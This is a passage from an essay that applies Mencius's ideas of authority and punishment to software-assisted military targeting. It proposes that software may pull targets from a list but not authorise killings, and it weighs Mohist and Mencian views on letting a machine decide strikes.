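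Mencius's distinction also suggests that machines should have more power to stop strikes than to start them, because killing someone requires standing and leaving him alone does not. When software warns that the intelligence on a building is old, a military could have the building automatically removed from the target list until a named officer has examined new evidence and restored it. In the Minab case, according to CNN, people could go ahead without acting on the alerts. This rule would capture much of the benefit of accurate software without letting the software authorise a killing. The drawback is that some real military targets would escape, and a commander might reasonably fear that they would kill his own soldiers.

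The objection still holds in one case. A machine acting alone might someday harm fewer innocents than the same machine with a conscientious human approver, perhaps because the person hesitates or overrules correct warnings. The Mohists judged wars by the benefit and harm to everyone, so they would probably let the machine decide. A strict supporter of appointment would refuse and accept the extra deaths, much as Tiwald accepts that people may have to endure a tyrant while they wait for a qualified leader. Mencius's remark that a sage would not kill one innocent person to gain the world does not settle this, because innocents die under either arrangement. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths should decide such a case has good reason to reject this part of Mencius's view.

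### Reading Mencius at this distance

Mencius lived more than two thousand years before computers, in a society that believed in Heaven's mandate, and neither Washington nor Tehran recognises him as an authority. Frettingham and Hwang (2018) argue in *The Tianxia System and the Search for a Common Ground* that some scholars comparing Chinese and Western ethics of war discount what is distinctive in the Chinese traditions, while others look so hard for common ground that they obscure more than they explain.

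Mencius's requirement that the attacker be Heaven's officer is stricter than the requirement of "competent authority" in Bain's list. King Xuan was the recognised ruler of Qi and commanded its army, so he would have a strong claim to be a competent authority in the modern sense, but Mencius denied that he had the authority to attack Yan. A modern government that has followed all its own procedures may still fail Mencius's requirement.

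The parts of the argument that depend on Heaven will not persuade people who do not believe in it, and a modern state has no agreed way to show that Heaven has appointed it. The argument about single strikes relies only on the ideas that someone can be guilty without everyone being entitled to punish him, that an official answers for the subordinates he uses, and that nobody should order a killing on other people's word alone. People who have never read Mencius can test these ideas against cases they know. Anyone who rejects them would have to explain why an officer who approved a school as a target without looking at it had done his job.
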